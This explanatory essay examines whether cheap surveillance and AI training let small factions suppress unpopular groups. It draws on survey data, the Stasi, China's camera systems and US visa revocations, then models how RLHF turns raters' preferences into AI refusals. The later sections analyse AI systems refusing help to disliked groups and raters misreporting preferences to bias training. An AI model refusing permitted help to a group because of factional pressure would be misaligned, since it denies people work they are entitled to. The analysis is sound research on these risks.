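PRRI described something close to this situation when it asked whether the government should revoke the citizenship of Americans it considers a threat to the country and deport them. Overall, 41% were in favour and 55% against, so the policy would lose a referendum. But 60% of Republicans were in favour, along with 38% of independents and 27% of Democrats, and Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time. PRRI did not name a group or specify how officials would decide who was a threat. Supporters could therefore agree on the penalty while thinking of different people, and their disagreement would protect nobody if officials chose the targets.

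Support for such a penalty is still far from government action. The Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship without their consent. Only 12% of PRRI's respondents thought their own side would be justified in imprisoning a dangerous political opponent without trial.

Officials have tried less drastic methods. FIRE (2025) accuses both parties of using government pressure to silence speech. Under President Biden, White House officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 vaccines. In September 2025 the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days. Neither case involved a new law or needed majority support. More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech* describes the pattern as escalating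 retaliation, in which the left had used its influence over cultural institutions to punish opponents and the right was threatening to use the government.

Americans' views of how free their country is also depend on who governs it. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the share of Democrats who thought free expression was heading in the right direction fell from 50% before the 2024 election to 17% once President Trump took office, while the share of Republicans rose from 24% to 66%. That optimism has not lasted, and in FIRE's *Americans have little confidence in either party to protect free speech* (2026), a survey from October 2026, 73% of the public thought free speech was heading in the wrong direction. Only 26% had much confidence in the Democratic Party to protect their First Amendment rights, and only 22% had much confidence in the Republican Party.

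The public is less neatly divided than its parties. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant et al., 2026) used a Pew Research Center survey of 10,357 adults to sort Americans into nine groups by political values. The four strongly partisan groups made up only 38% of the public, 21% on the right and 17% on the left. Even within the right, 53% of the most combative group liked seeing politicians humiliate their opponents, compared with 5% of the most moderate group. But the strongly partisan groups are the most likely to vote and follow politics, so politicians may hear from them more than from the other 62%.

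### Support for free speech in general

Polls offer plenty of evidence that partisans still believe in free speech. Buchanan (2026), in *Freedom Forum*, reports a survey in which 91% of respondents called the First Amendment vital to America. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly support free speech — but 10% endorse calls to violence* reports that over 80% of Americans across party lines told YouGov that free speech involves dealing with disagreement. PRRI found that 82% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans say protest against unfair treatment by the government always makes the country better.

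Such answers are weak evidence of how people would treat a group they hate, since researchers have found broad agreement on the principle alongside intolerance of particular groups ever since they began asking. Support also weakens when a question sets the principle against another value. The Institute for Governance and Civics' *Wave 2 Crosstabs (General Population)* (2025) reports a Florida State University survey of 1,447 adults, in which 37% agreed that free expression should sometimes give way to social harmony and inclusivity, 43% disagreed and 20% did neither. Crozier's *Four in 10 students say 'offensive speech' should be crime* (2026) reports more support for restrictions among undergraduates, though students are not typical of all adults.

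FIRE's 2024 survey is better evidence of tolerance because it asked people about ideas they had just called the most offensive on a list. Even so, 59% would have kept a book expressing such an idea in the library, and 71% would not have wanted someone fired for expressing it.

Losing power may also make people value free speech more. YouGov asked in 2022, and again after Trump's return to office, whether limiting some people's speech can expand free speech for all. Agreement fell from 40% to 28% among Democrats and from 24% to 22% among Republicans. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who saw the government as the biggest threat to free speech rose from 28% to 48%. Some of these Democrats may have changed their minds about the principle, and others may not have trusted the new administration to decide whose speech to limit.

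Either motive gives a major party its own reasons to resist repression of the governing party's targets. Communists had no such ally in 1954. The party may be selective about whom it helps. In AP-NORC's *Many concerned about political violence and threats to free speech* (2025), a poll of 1,289 adults, Republicans worried more about threats to conservatives' speech and Democrats more about threats to liberals' speech. A group that neither party counts as its own gets little protection this way. Racist groups may be in that position, since 30% of Republicans name them as the group they like least.

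## How cheaper surveillance lowers the support repression needs (1989–2026)

A group that neither party will defend still has some protection if silencing it takes a lot of money and labour. This is part of the fourth assumption, that a ban needs a majority to adopt and enforce it. Most of the evidence so far has been about adoption. Enforcement has become much cheaper since 1989, when the East German state and its huge secret police collapsed, and a ban that is cheaper to enforce may need fewer supporters.

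Suppose a faction makes up a share *s* of a population of *N* people, and each member would pay *b* to have a ban enforced. If enforcement costs *C*, the faction can afford it when

*s* × *N* × *b* ≥ *C*

The smallest share of the population that can pay for a ban is therefore *C* ÷ (*N* × *b*). In a population of 10 million where each supporter would pay $20, a ban that costs $100 million to enforce needs the support of half the population, but one that costs $10 million needs only 5%. In the example of the thousand voters, each of the eight groups had enemies who made up 10% of the public. In this larger population, each of those eight factions could raise $20 million, which is too little to enforce its ban at the higher cost but enough at the lower one.

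But a faction that can pay for enforcement also needs the authority to enforce. A faction with 10% of the vote cannot pass a national law, however cheap the law would be to carry out. The calculation applies only where a faction can act without a national majority. It might control a town council, a government agency or an online platform, or an old law might already give an official the power the faction needs.

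The formula also assumes that every member pays, although many would leave the cost to others. But one donor with $10 million can replace 500,000 people giving $20 each. *"Free" Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost* (Lipton, 2026) describes how vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors already help local American police get licence-plate readers, drones and face recognition for free, bypassing local oversight. These donors may only want less crime, but a town can still end up with equipment its voters would have refused to buy.

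### People willing to do the work

A faction also needs people who will carry out its orders. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on almost 100,000 full-time employees by 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991). DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate of about 189,000 informers in the same year. East Germany had about 16 million people, so roughly one in 55 was a Stasi employee or informer.

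At that ratio, a population of 10 million would need about 180,000 enforcers. If one in ten members of a faction would take such work, the faction would need 1.8 million members, or 18% of the public, so none of the eight factions could staff its own ban. If automation did nine tenths of the work, a faction with 1.8% of the public could find enough people. These figures overstate what a single ban requires, because the Stasi watched a whole society. The study that DW reports found that ideology was the informers' main motive, which gives some support to the assumption that enforcers come mainly from a faction's own believers.

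A large bureaucracy of human agents may also threaten the dictator who employs it, and in-person mass surveillance damages trust and economic growth (Xu 2020, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*). Digital surveillance needs fewer agents and is easier to hide.

If machines replaced soldiers and officials as well as informers, a very small group might be able to seize power and hold it with almost no public support. That would take much more than surveillance. The East German government had plenty of information about its opponents in 1989 and still lost power. A government that knows who is protesting still needs people to stop them, unless it has machines that can use force.

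### What it costs to follow someone

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated how far the cost of tracking a person had fallen. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote there that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance took so many officers that the police rarely attempted it.

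*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates these costs, counting an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. The last column below applies its figures to the $20 million that each 10% faction could raise.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days | People a faction could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following secretly | $275 | $184,800 | about 108 |
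| One car with a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 | about 280 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $0.36 | $240 | about 83,000 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 | about 670,000 |

A faction that followed people by car could watch the leaders of a group it disliked, but phone records let it watch every member of almost any group.

These figures leave out the cost of equipment and, perhaps more seriously, the cost of reviewing what the police collect. A month of location records for 670,000 people is of little use if nobody can examine it. Until recently people had to read such records themselves, which could use up the labour that GPS saved on the street.

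Software can now do much of this reading. Suppose someone wanted to check the social media accounts of all 10 million people by hand, at half an hour each. That would take 5 million hours and cost $250 million at $50 an hour. Even if everyone supported the project and gave $20, they would raise only $200 million. If software could check each account for ten cents, the total would be $1 million, which a faction with 0.5% of the public could pay. Ten cents is an assumption, but a small faction could still pay at much higher prices. At $1 an account, a faction with 5% of the public could just cover the cost.

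### Facial recognition and arrests in China

China provides evidence on whether surveillance technology replaces police labour and makes repression more effective. It cannot be used to test whether a small faction can bypass a majority, because it has no competitive national elections.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local police purchases of facial-recognition software with reports of unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs.

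Measuring whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because places with more unrest bought more of the software. Some weather makes protest more likely, so the researchers compared how much unrest such weather produced in places with more and less of the software. An extra standard deviation of past police purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought cameras. Software bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction was not due to local governments being modern or well run.

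The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and the places that bought more software could differ in unmeasured ways. The counts of unrest come from GDELT, the same error-prone news database that Claassen and Gibson used. Beraja and colleagues caution that they are not claiming China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Xu studied an older system, the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases to identity checks at hotels and stations, internet monitoring and eventually street cameras. An official told Xu that when a petitioner on the police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The police don't have to follow the petitioner around or guard every station.

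Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that had it with changes in those that did not. Counties with the new street cameras detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, a large difference given that the average was 0.13. Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts also rose 4% to 12% more in places that completed the first phase early, depending on the statistical method.

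The system saved labour but raised security spending. This can happen because a government may make more arrests when each one takes less work. The enforcement-cost model allows for this outcome, since a lower cost per ban can lead to more bans and higher total spending. The fall in police hiring is therefore not a sign of less repression.

Xu also found that welfare spending grew more slowly where surveillance expanded. Xu proposes that a government that can't identify its serious opponents has to keep the wider public content with benefits, so that moderates won't join a protest. Once it can find the opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If so, better surveillance reduces the public goodwill that even a government without elections needs.

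People may also object less to digital surveillance. In other work by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), human and digital surveillance both discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance was less intrusive and so could expand quickly with little resistance. This technology is also spreading beyond China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it from China after domestic unrest.

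### Finding students to deport

The United States began its own campaign, called "Catch and Revoke", in March 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other terrorist groups. According to *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in March that the government had revoked at least 300 visas, mostly those of students and visitors. The department also told student visa applicants to make their accounts public.

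Two academic associations sued, arguing that the government was punishing people for pro-Palestinian opinions. Young (2025), in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the judge's decision after a nine-day trial, sets out how officials chose whom to remove:

1. Analysts in the Department of Homeland Security wrote a report on a person.
2. An official there decided whether to refer the person to the State Department.
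3. A senior State Department official could then approve cancelling a visa. If the person was a permanent resident, Rubio had to make the decision personally.

Very few people had to cooperate. The intelligence office had about 1,000 analysts and wrote 25,000 to 30,000 reports a year. The 100 to 200 reports on student protests equalled less than 1% of a year's output. About ten analysts did most of this work, some from units that normally dealt with terrorism or cybersecurity, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*.

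Reason (2025) reports that the department told the analysts to review all 5,000 names on Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. A private group had therefore done much of the searching at no cost to the government. In the model's terms, a small faction paid for part of the enforcement and an agency supplied the authority.

AI's contribution is less clear. EFF, a digital-rights group, describes the use of AI and other data tools but notes that the programme's full scope is uncertain, and the trial revealed a good deal of human work. The government may not have needed AI at this scale. If each account took half an hour to read, ten agents could read 50,000 in about a year, at a cost of around $1.25 million. Automation would matter much more if officials wanted to check everyone's posts continually, or if an organisation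 with a small budget were doing the checking.

The officials also did not have to win a vote on deporting students over their opinions, because immigration law already let the Secretary of State deport noncitizens whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. Before 2025 the government had used this power only a handful of times, and Young found no evidence that it had ever done so over speech inside the country. The administration had won a national election, so this is not a case of a 10% faction acting alone, but it did not need majority support for this particular policy.

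A campaign can also need few resources because punishing a few people frightens many others. AAUP, the professors' association that helped bring the case, quotes Young's finding that the officials meant to "target a few for speaking out" to silence others with similar views. Buchanan (2026), in *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules*, reports that noncitizens at Stanford's student newspaper, who were in the country legally, quit, refused assignments, withheld articles or asked for anonymity. If fear spreads this easily, the resources needed to silence a group depend on how many people the government has to punish, and hardly at all on the group's size.

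### What courts can add to the cost

Judges have repeatedly ruled against the campaign. In September 2025, Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and that Rubio and Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had deliberately violated that freedom. In January 2026 he declared the policy void. In August a California judge, Noel Wise, found the laws behind the deportations unconstitutional (Raymond, 2026, *Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*).

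These are real obstacles, and no majority had to vote for them, but they came slowly. The associations sued in March 2025, and Young took ten months to set the policy aside. By then the arrests had already served as a warning to other students. The remedy was also narrow. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for 'Breathtaking' Free Speech Plot* (2026) reports that Young declined to issue a broad injunction. He instead gave members of the two associations an easier way to challenge changes to their immigration status, and the appeals court suspended that part of the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the associations. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* records that the government had appealed in February.

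Courts could also make surveillance more expensive. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, judges should treat it as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy. Police would then usually need a warrant, and the legal work would replace some of the practical difficulty that technology had removed. Tracking a suspect for 28 days costs $240 by GPS and $70,760 by beeper, so GPS easily meets the test. The saving from using a beeper instead of following the suspect with five cars is too small to meet it.

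The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, as Bankston and Soltani admit, and a series of smaller reductions could avoid meeting it. The law also lags behind newer tools. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that AI analysis of city camera footage should count as a search under the Supreme Court's recent decisions, but describes the question as open. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so it does little about an employer or a platform that searches for members of an unpopular group.

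Record-keeping is a weaker safeguard. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that logs of who searched a location database record abuse after it has happened. Police officers have used such databases to stalk former partners and harass rivals. The logs can help convict an officer, but only if someone in authority wants to prosecute, and there may be no such person when the misuse is official policy.

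### Encryption, errors and evasion

Encryption makes private messages harder to monitor, which helps people who organise in secret. It does not help people who want to speak in public, which is the freedom that political tolerance is about. It also does not hide a phone's location, because phones regularly report their position to the network so that they can receive calls. A group that communicates only through encrypted messages avoids some surveillance but gives up public speech, which is part of the freedom it wanted to protect.

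Software also makes mistakes, but these may not make enforcement much harder. Suppose officials want to find 500 people among 50,000 visa holders, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It flags 450 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. But officials who check every flag have to read only 1,440 accounts instead of 50,000, which is 97% fewer.

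Errors hinder repression only if officials want to avoid them, and in the student cases officials seem to have tolerated many. *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes files on five students that repeated accusations from Canary Mission and similar groups without checking them. One of the five was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student whom the government arrested over an opinion article she had co-written. According to Reason, analysts tried to link her to a campus group she did not belong to. Such mistakes contributed to the government's losses in court, but they may also have frightened more people, since even a student who has never joined a protest can't be sure of being left alone.

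People under surveillance can also use cheap technology, including AI, to publish anonymously, warn each other about police activity and document abuses. In the model, each dollar they spend on protecting themselves raises the cost of enforcement. Suppose a group's 100,000 members each spend $20, and each dollar adds $5 to that cost. The cost of the ban rises from $10 million to $20 million, and the share of the public needed to pay for it rises from 5% to 10%. Each of the eight factions could then raise exactly what its ban cost. If each dollar added only $1, the share needed would rise to just 6%, and all eight factions would have money left over.

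Nobody has measured that ratio, but the Chinese studies contain some signs that people adapt. By 2017 the counties that had received cameras early were detaining about as many activists as the others. Xu suggests that people may have learned to hide, or that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that surveillance made people more obedient at first, but that the effect weakened as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. That should help people who had been more afraid than they needed to be, but it won't help those the police intend to arrest.

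## Training one AI on many people's preferences (2017–2026)

Surveillance technology makes a ban easier to enforce, but someone still has to decide to impose it. AI training offers a new way to decide, since one system can apply many people's pooled preferences in every conversation. Some people will want it to refuse to help a group they dislike. If they name different groups, the system may refuse to help all of those groups or none of them, depending on how training combines the preferences.

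### From comparisons to one score

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, traces it to research from 2017 showing that people's judgements could teach a system tasks that were hard to specify in advance. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the standard procedure has three stages:

1. Raters compare two answers and choose the one they prefer.
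2. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the AI so that its answers earn higher scores.

The reward model usually assumes that

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here r is an answer's score, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If one scores a point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose that answer 73% of the time.

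Suppose an unpopular group asks a chatbot for help with a leaflet, and 70% of raters prefer an answer that helps to one that refuses. The model fits these choices best when it scores the helpful answer ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, points above the refusal. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the helpful answer 70% of the time, because the model does not account for who made each choice.

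In the third stage, this gap changes how the AI behaves. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the AI's earlier behaviour. If the AI helped and refused equally often at first, the odds of helping after training are e^(0.85 ÷ β) to 1. When β is 1, the AI helps 70% of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds are nearly 5,000 to 1, so the AI almost always gives the majority's answer, even though only 70% of people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty, which would keep the AI's answers in proportion to people's preferences.

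The collapse protects the unpopular group here because most raters wanted the AI to help it. If 70% had preferred a refusal, the AI would almost never help. Proportionate answers would be odd in another way, since the AI would refuse the group's requests three times in ten and members could just ask again.

### Three factions and three rules

The thousand-voter example includes the number of supporters and opponents, but not how much they care. Suppose 100 people are deciding which groups an AI should refuse to help. Factions A, B and C have 30 members each, and each faction wants to restrict a different group. A member gains 5 points from restricting their own target and loses 1 from each other restriction. The remaining ten people lose 1 point from every restriction. These invented numbers represent people who care a lot about restricting one group and would mildly prefer to leave everyone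 else alone.

If people vote on each restriction separately, a majority rejects all three, 70 to 30. If gains and losses are added up instead, all three pass. For example, Faction A's restriction gives its 30 members a total gain of 150 and the other 70 people a total loss of 70, for a net gain of 80. A rule that restricts a group whenever any faction objects to it also adopts all three.

This sum leaves out the people the restrictions would silence. If two of the ten belong to each target group, and each of them loses 50 when the AI refuses to help that group, the total for each restriction is 150 − 100 − 68 = −18, and the restriction fails.

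| Aggregation rule | Target groups' losses left out | Target groups' losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | rejects each, 70 to 30 | rejects each, 70 to 30 |
| Adding up gains and losses | adopts each, +80 | rejects each, −18 |
| Any faction's objection is enough | adopts all three | adopts all three |

Even when the sum counts everyone, it protects small groups poorly. A target group with two members among the 100 is safe only if each of them loses more than 41, and a group with one member is safe only if that person loses more than 81.

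Those losses also count only if somebody asks the people who bear them. If a group makes up 2% of the public, a random sample of 50 raters has about a 36% chance of including none of its members. Real raters are not a random sample, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an AI trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those answers, not society's preferences.

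Perhaps the sum should leave out the 5, since it represents satisfaction at someone else's silence. Every restriction then fails easily. Neuman similarly argues that preferences are evidence about how an AI should behave but not the final standard, because a discriminatory policy can be popular and still unjust. But someone then has to decide which preferences to leave out, and adding up preferences cannot settle that.

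### How reward models would treat the factions

RLHF is closer to the majority vote than to the sum. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. If there are only two answers, the one that most raters prefer wins. A reward model would therefore reject all three restrictions if each comparison concerned only one group.

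When a rater compares two responses, the comparison does not record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues present this mainly as a defect. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a federal scheme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. No method that uses only comparisons can reliably correct this, because two populations can make identical choices and still differ in how much is at stake for each person.

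In the three-faction example, the same defect protects the target groups, because each faction's strong feelings count for no more than other people's mild ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

This complicates attempts to improve on RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far training methods can fall short of the highest average satisfaction. RLHF did worse than Nash learning, which trains an AI to give answers that do at least as well as any rival's in head-to-head comparisons. But in the example, if the target groups are missing from the data, adopting all three restrictions gives the highest average satisfaction. A method can therefore do better on this measure and leave unpopular groups worse off. The paper itself says that high average satisfaction is not enough for a population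 with diverse preferences.

A reward model can also adopt a restriction that few people want, for example when some raters have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some ratings record a stable preference, some a weak one and some none at all. Suppose the members of B and C do not care how the AI treats A's target, and choose at random. Half of their 60 choices then favour the restriction, and adding A's 30 members makes it 60 to 40 in favour. The same happens with the other two targets, so all three restrictions pass, one at a time, although only 30 people want each one.

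The same weakness appeared when indifferent voters stayed at home. It matters only when a faction outnumbers the people who consistently oppose restrictions, and ten such people in 100 may be unrealistically few. In Gibson's 2005 survey, 28.9% of Americans would have tolerated rallies by all four groups they were asked about. With 29 firm opponents of a restriction and 30 firm supporters, the result would be close to a tie.

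The list of answers that raters compare also matters. Suppose it also includes a refusal that lectures the user and one that insults them. Everyone prefers the plain refusal to these two, but the 30 members of faction A prefer even the insult to helping their target, while the other 70 prefer helping to any refusal.

| Answer | Average share preferring it to each alternative |
|---|---|
| Help | 70% |
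| Refuse plainly | 77% |
| Refuse and lecture, or refuse and insult | lower |

The plain refusal wins, although 70% of raters would rather the AI helped, because every rater prefers it to both of the bad refusals. With only one bad refusal on the list, the plain refusal would average 65% and helping would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often, so a real reward model may behave differently. Still, a developer who chooses which answers to compare could unintentionally influence the result.

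Raters could also do this deliberately. Suppose everything else is the same, but faction A's members would rather see the AI help their target than insult anyone. If they answer honestly, helping narrowly beats the plain refusal, with an average of 80% against 77%. If they pretend to prefer the insult, the plain refusal wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. But to exploit it, a faction's members would need to make up many of the raters and guess which answers they were going to see.

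A united majority can exploit other methods more thoroughly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a proposal for driverless cars that describes each person's moral views as a list of weights and averages the lists. Even when everyone reports their views honestly, a minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the two sides' weights are unrelated, and about one in eight if they are nearly opposite. If both sides misreport their views to get their way, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome. These results are for two blocs, so they apply better to a public split into two parties than to one divided among many factions.

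### Letting any group object

Many researchers worry more about majorities ignoring minorities' warnings than about scattered dislikes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting among raters can under-represent some social groups, and that AI systems trained on the results inherit the bias. For example, if most raters fail to recognise an insult, the AI learns from the majority label that the insult is acceptable.

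Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for what majority labels miss. They used 350 conversations with a chatbot, in which 123 people had judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI model marks which concepts each conversation contains, such as a false claim or the chatbot changing the subject.
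2. A program finds combinations of concepts that predict when a rater will answer "unsafe". Each combination becomes a rule.
3. The researchers find rules in the same way for the majority of all raters and for the majority within each demographic group, then compare them.

Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The groups also differed from each other. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College graduates objected to a reply about drinking tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but people with less education did not.

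Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the AI takes account of whatever any group considers harmful. This would protect a group from insults that others overlook, but it is very close to the third rule in the table. Such rules can only mark more replies as unsafe, so if one group had a rule that any sympathetic treatment of atheists is unsafe, atheists could not add a rule to cancel it.

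The restrictions would also accumulate. If eight groups each objected to a different 5% of the AI's replies, the AI would withhold 40% of them, although seven of the eight groups would have allowed each withheld reply.

The study does not show this happening. It groups people by age, sex, education and race, not by their political enemies, and the disagreements it describes are mostly about misinformation and advice. The rules are also imperfect summaries of what people think. In a test on five AI models acting as raters, the rules matched 71% to 83% of the models' labels. Some human raters also misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even if the chatbot had replied safely. A policy that adopts every group's rules might adopt such mistakes too.

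A narrower version would let each group add rules only about replies that attack its own members. Faction A could then object to insults against itself, but not to the AI helping the people Faction A targets. That would remove most of the danger, though people disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, a devout person might sincerely consider an atheist's leaflet an attack.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related way of giving weight to objections. Raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases where a user had tried to trick an AI into misbehaving. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each reply, and compared replies by the low end of their ranges. This reduced the failure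 rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

That kind of caution makes sense for bomb instructions, where a few strong objections should outweigh many people's convenience. For a disputed leaflet, one faction's strong objections would count heavily against helping. Objections to refusing would count as heavily only if the raters included people whom the refusal would hurt.

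### Developers' written principles

The argument so far depends on raters following their own preferences, but developers often tell them what to prefer. According to OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, a public document about how OpenAI's models should behave, was meant to guide the researchers and raters who produce training data. Raters who follow such instructions are helping the company apply its rules rather than voting on what the rules should be.

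*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence, or act as an authority entitled to decide. The role affects how a developer should treat disagreement. If raters are only extending the designers' judgement, a dissenter has probably made a mistake and it is reasonable to average out the dissent, but if they are supposed to speak for the public, averaging may erase a minority's views.

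AI models can now do much of the comparing themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a much longer document of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to write artificial training data and rank responses.

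Much of how a current model treats an unpopular group therefore depends on what a company's staff write down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. This weakens the case that an AI would turn the public's scattered dislikes into policy, since no public majority or faction has to agree to what the staff write.

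It also makes protection depend on a small number of people. Under the Model Spec, models should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Such a rule can protect a group that most people would silence, much as the Supreme Court has protected racist groups. But the staff who write such rules could also write one against a group that hardly anyone had asked them to restrict, as Gibson believed elites had done during the Red Scare.

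Models do not follow written principles perfectly. OpenAI says that training can lag behind changes to its Model Spec, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour the company did not intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how closely models follow the document. Human ratings can also influence how a model interprets its rules. In the 2025 exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked chatbot answers, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The company acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected its interpretation.

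That exercise is some of the best evidence of what public input changes. The participants lived in 19 countries, and each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each. On average they agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises what OpenAI did about the differences:

| Participants' preference | OpenAI's decision |
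|---|---|
| Clearer permission to write political content for a broad audience | adopted |
| More freedom to tailor political content to particular audiences | rejected, because of the risk of mass political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | deferred for more research |

In each case the participants preferred fewer restrictions than the company did. This is some evidence against the fear that consulting the public makes an AI more repressive. But OpenAI chose the prompts and did not ask people whom they disliked. It also looked for preferences shared across the whole sample, which would have filtered out a dislike held by one person in ten. A procedure that collected every group's complaints might have produced a longer list of restrictions.

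OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they approved of the final changes. It also says public input is less likely to alter the rules with the most authority, which users cannot override.

### Several AIs, or one that users can adjust

If the trouble comes from having one policy for everyone, developers could offer several. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, not because their members share aims. If so, trying to align AI with a common set of values may impose one group's values on others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose many AI systems instead of one, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role.

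Another approach is to let each person adjust their own AI. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* observes that a model trained on aggregated preferences poorly matches each of the unusual tastes of someone who has several. Such people are common. If the public splits 70–30 on three unrelated questions, only about a third of people are in the majority on all three.

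Personal settings would help the target groups in the three-faction example a great deal. Faction A's members could set their own AIs to refuse to help the group they dislike, but they were never going to ask for that help. They wanted the AI to refuse other people. Personal settings satisfy people's preferences about their own use of an AI but ignore their preferences about everyone else's use, which include the intolerant ones. The target groups would therefore still get help, and the factions would lose only the satisfaction of silencing them.

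OpenAI's Model Spec already separates a fairly small set of hard rules from a larger set of defaults, and users can change defaults such as tone or even point of view. The company has also raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults that reflect different values. Adjustable defaults leave fewer decisions for everyone to make together, but the remaining decisions matter more because nobody can opt out of a hard rule.

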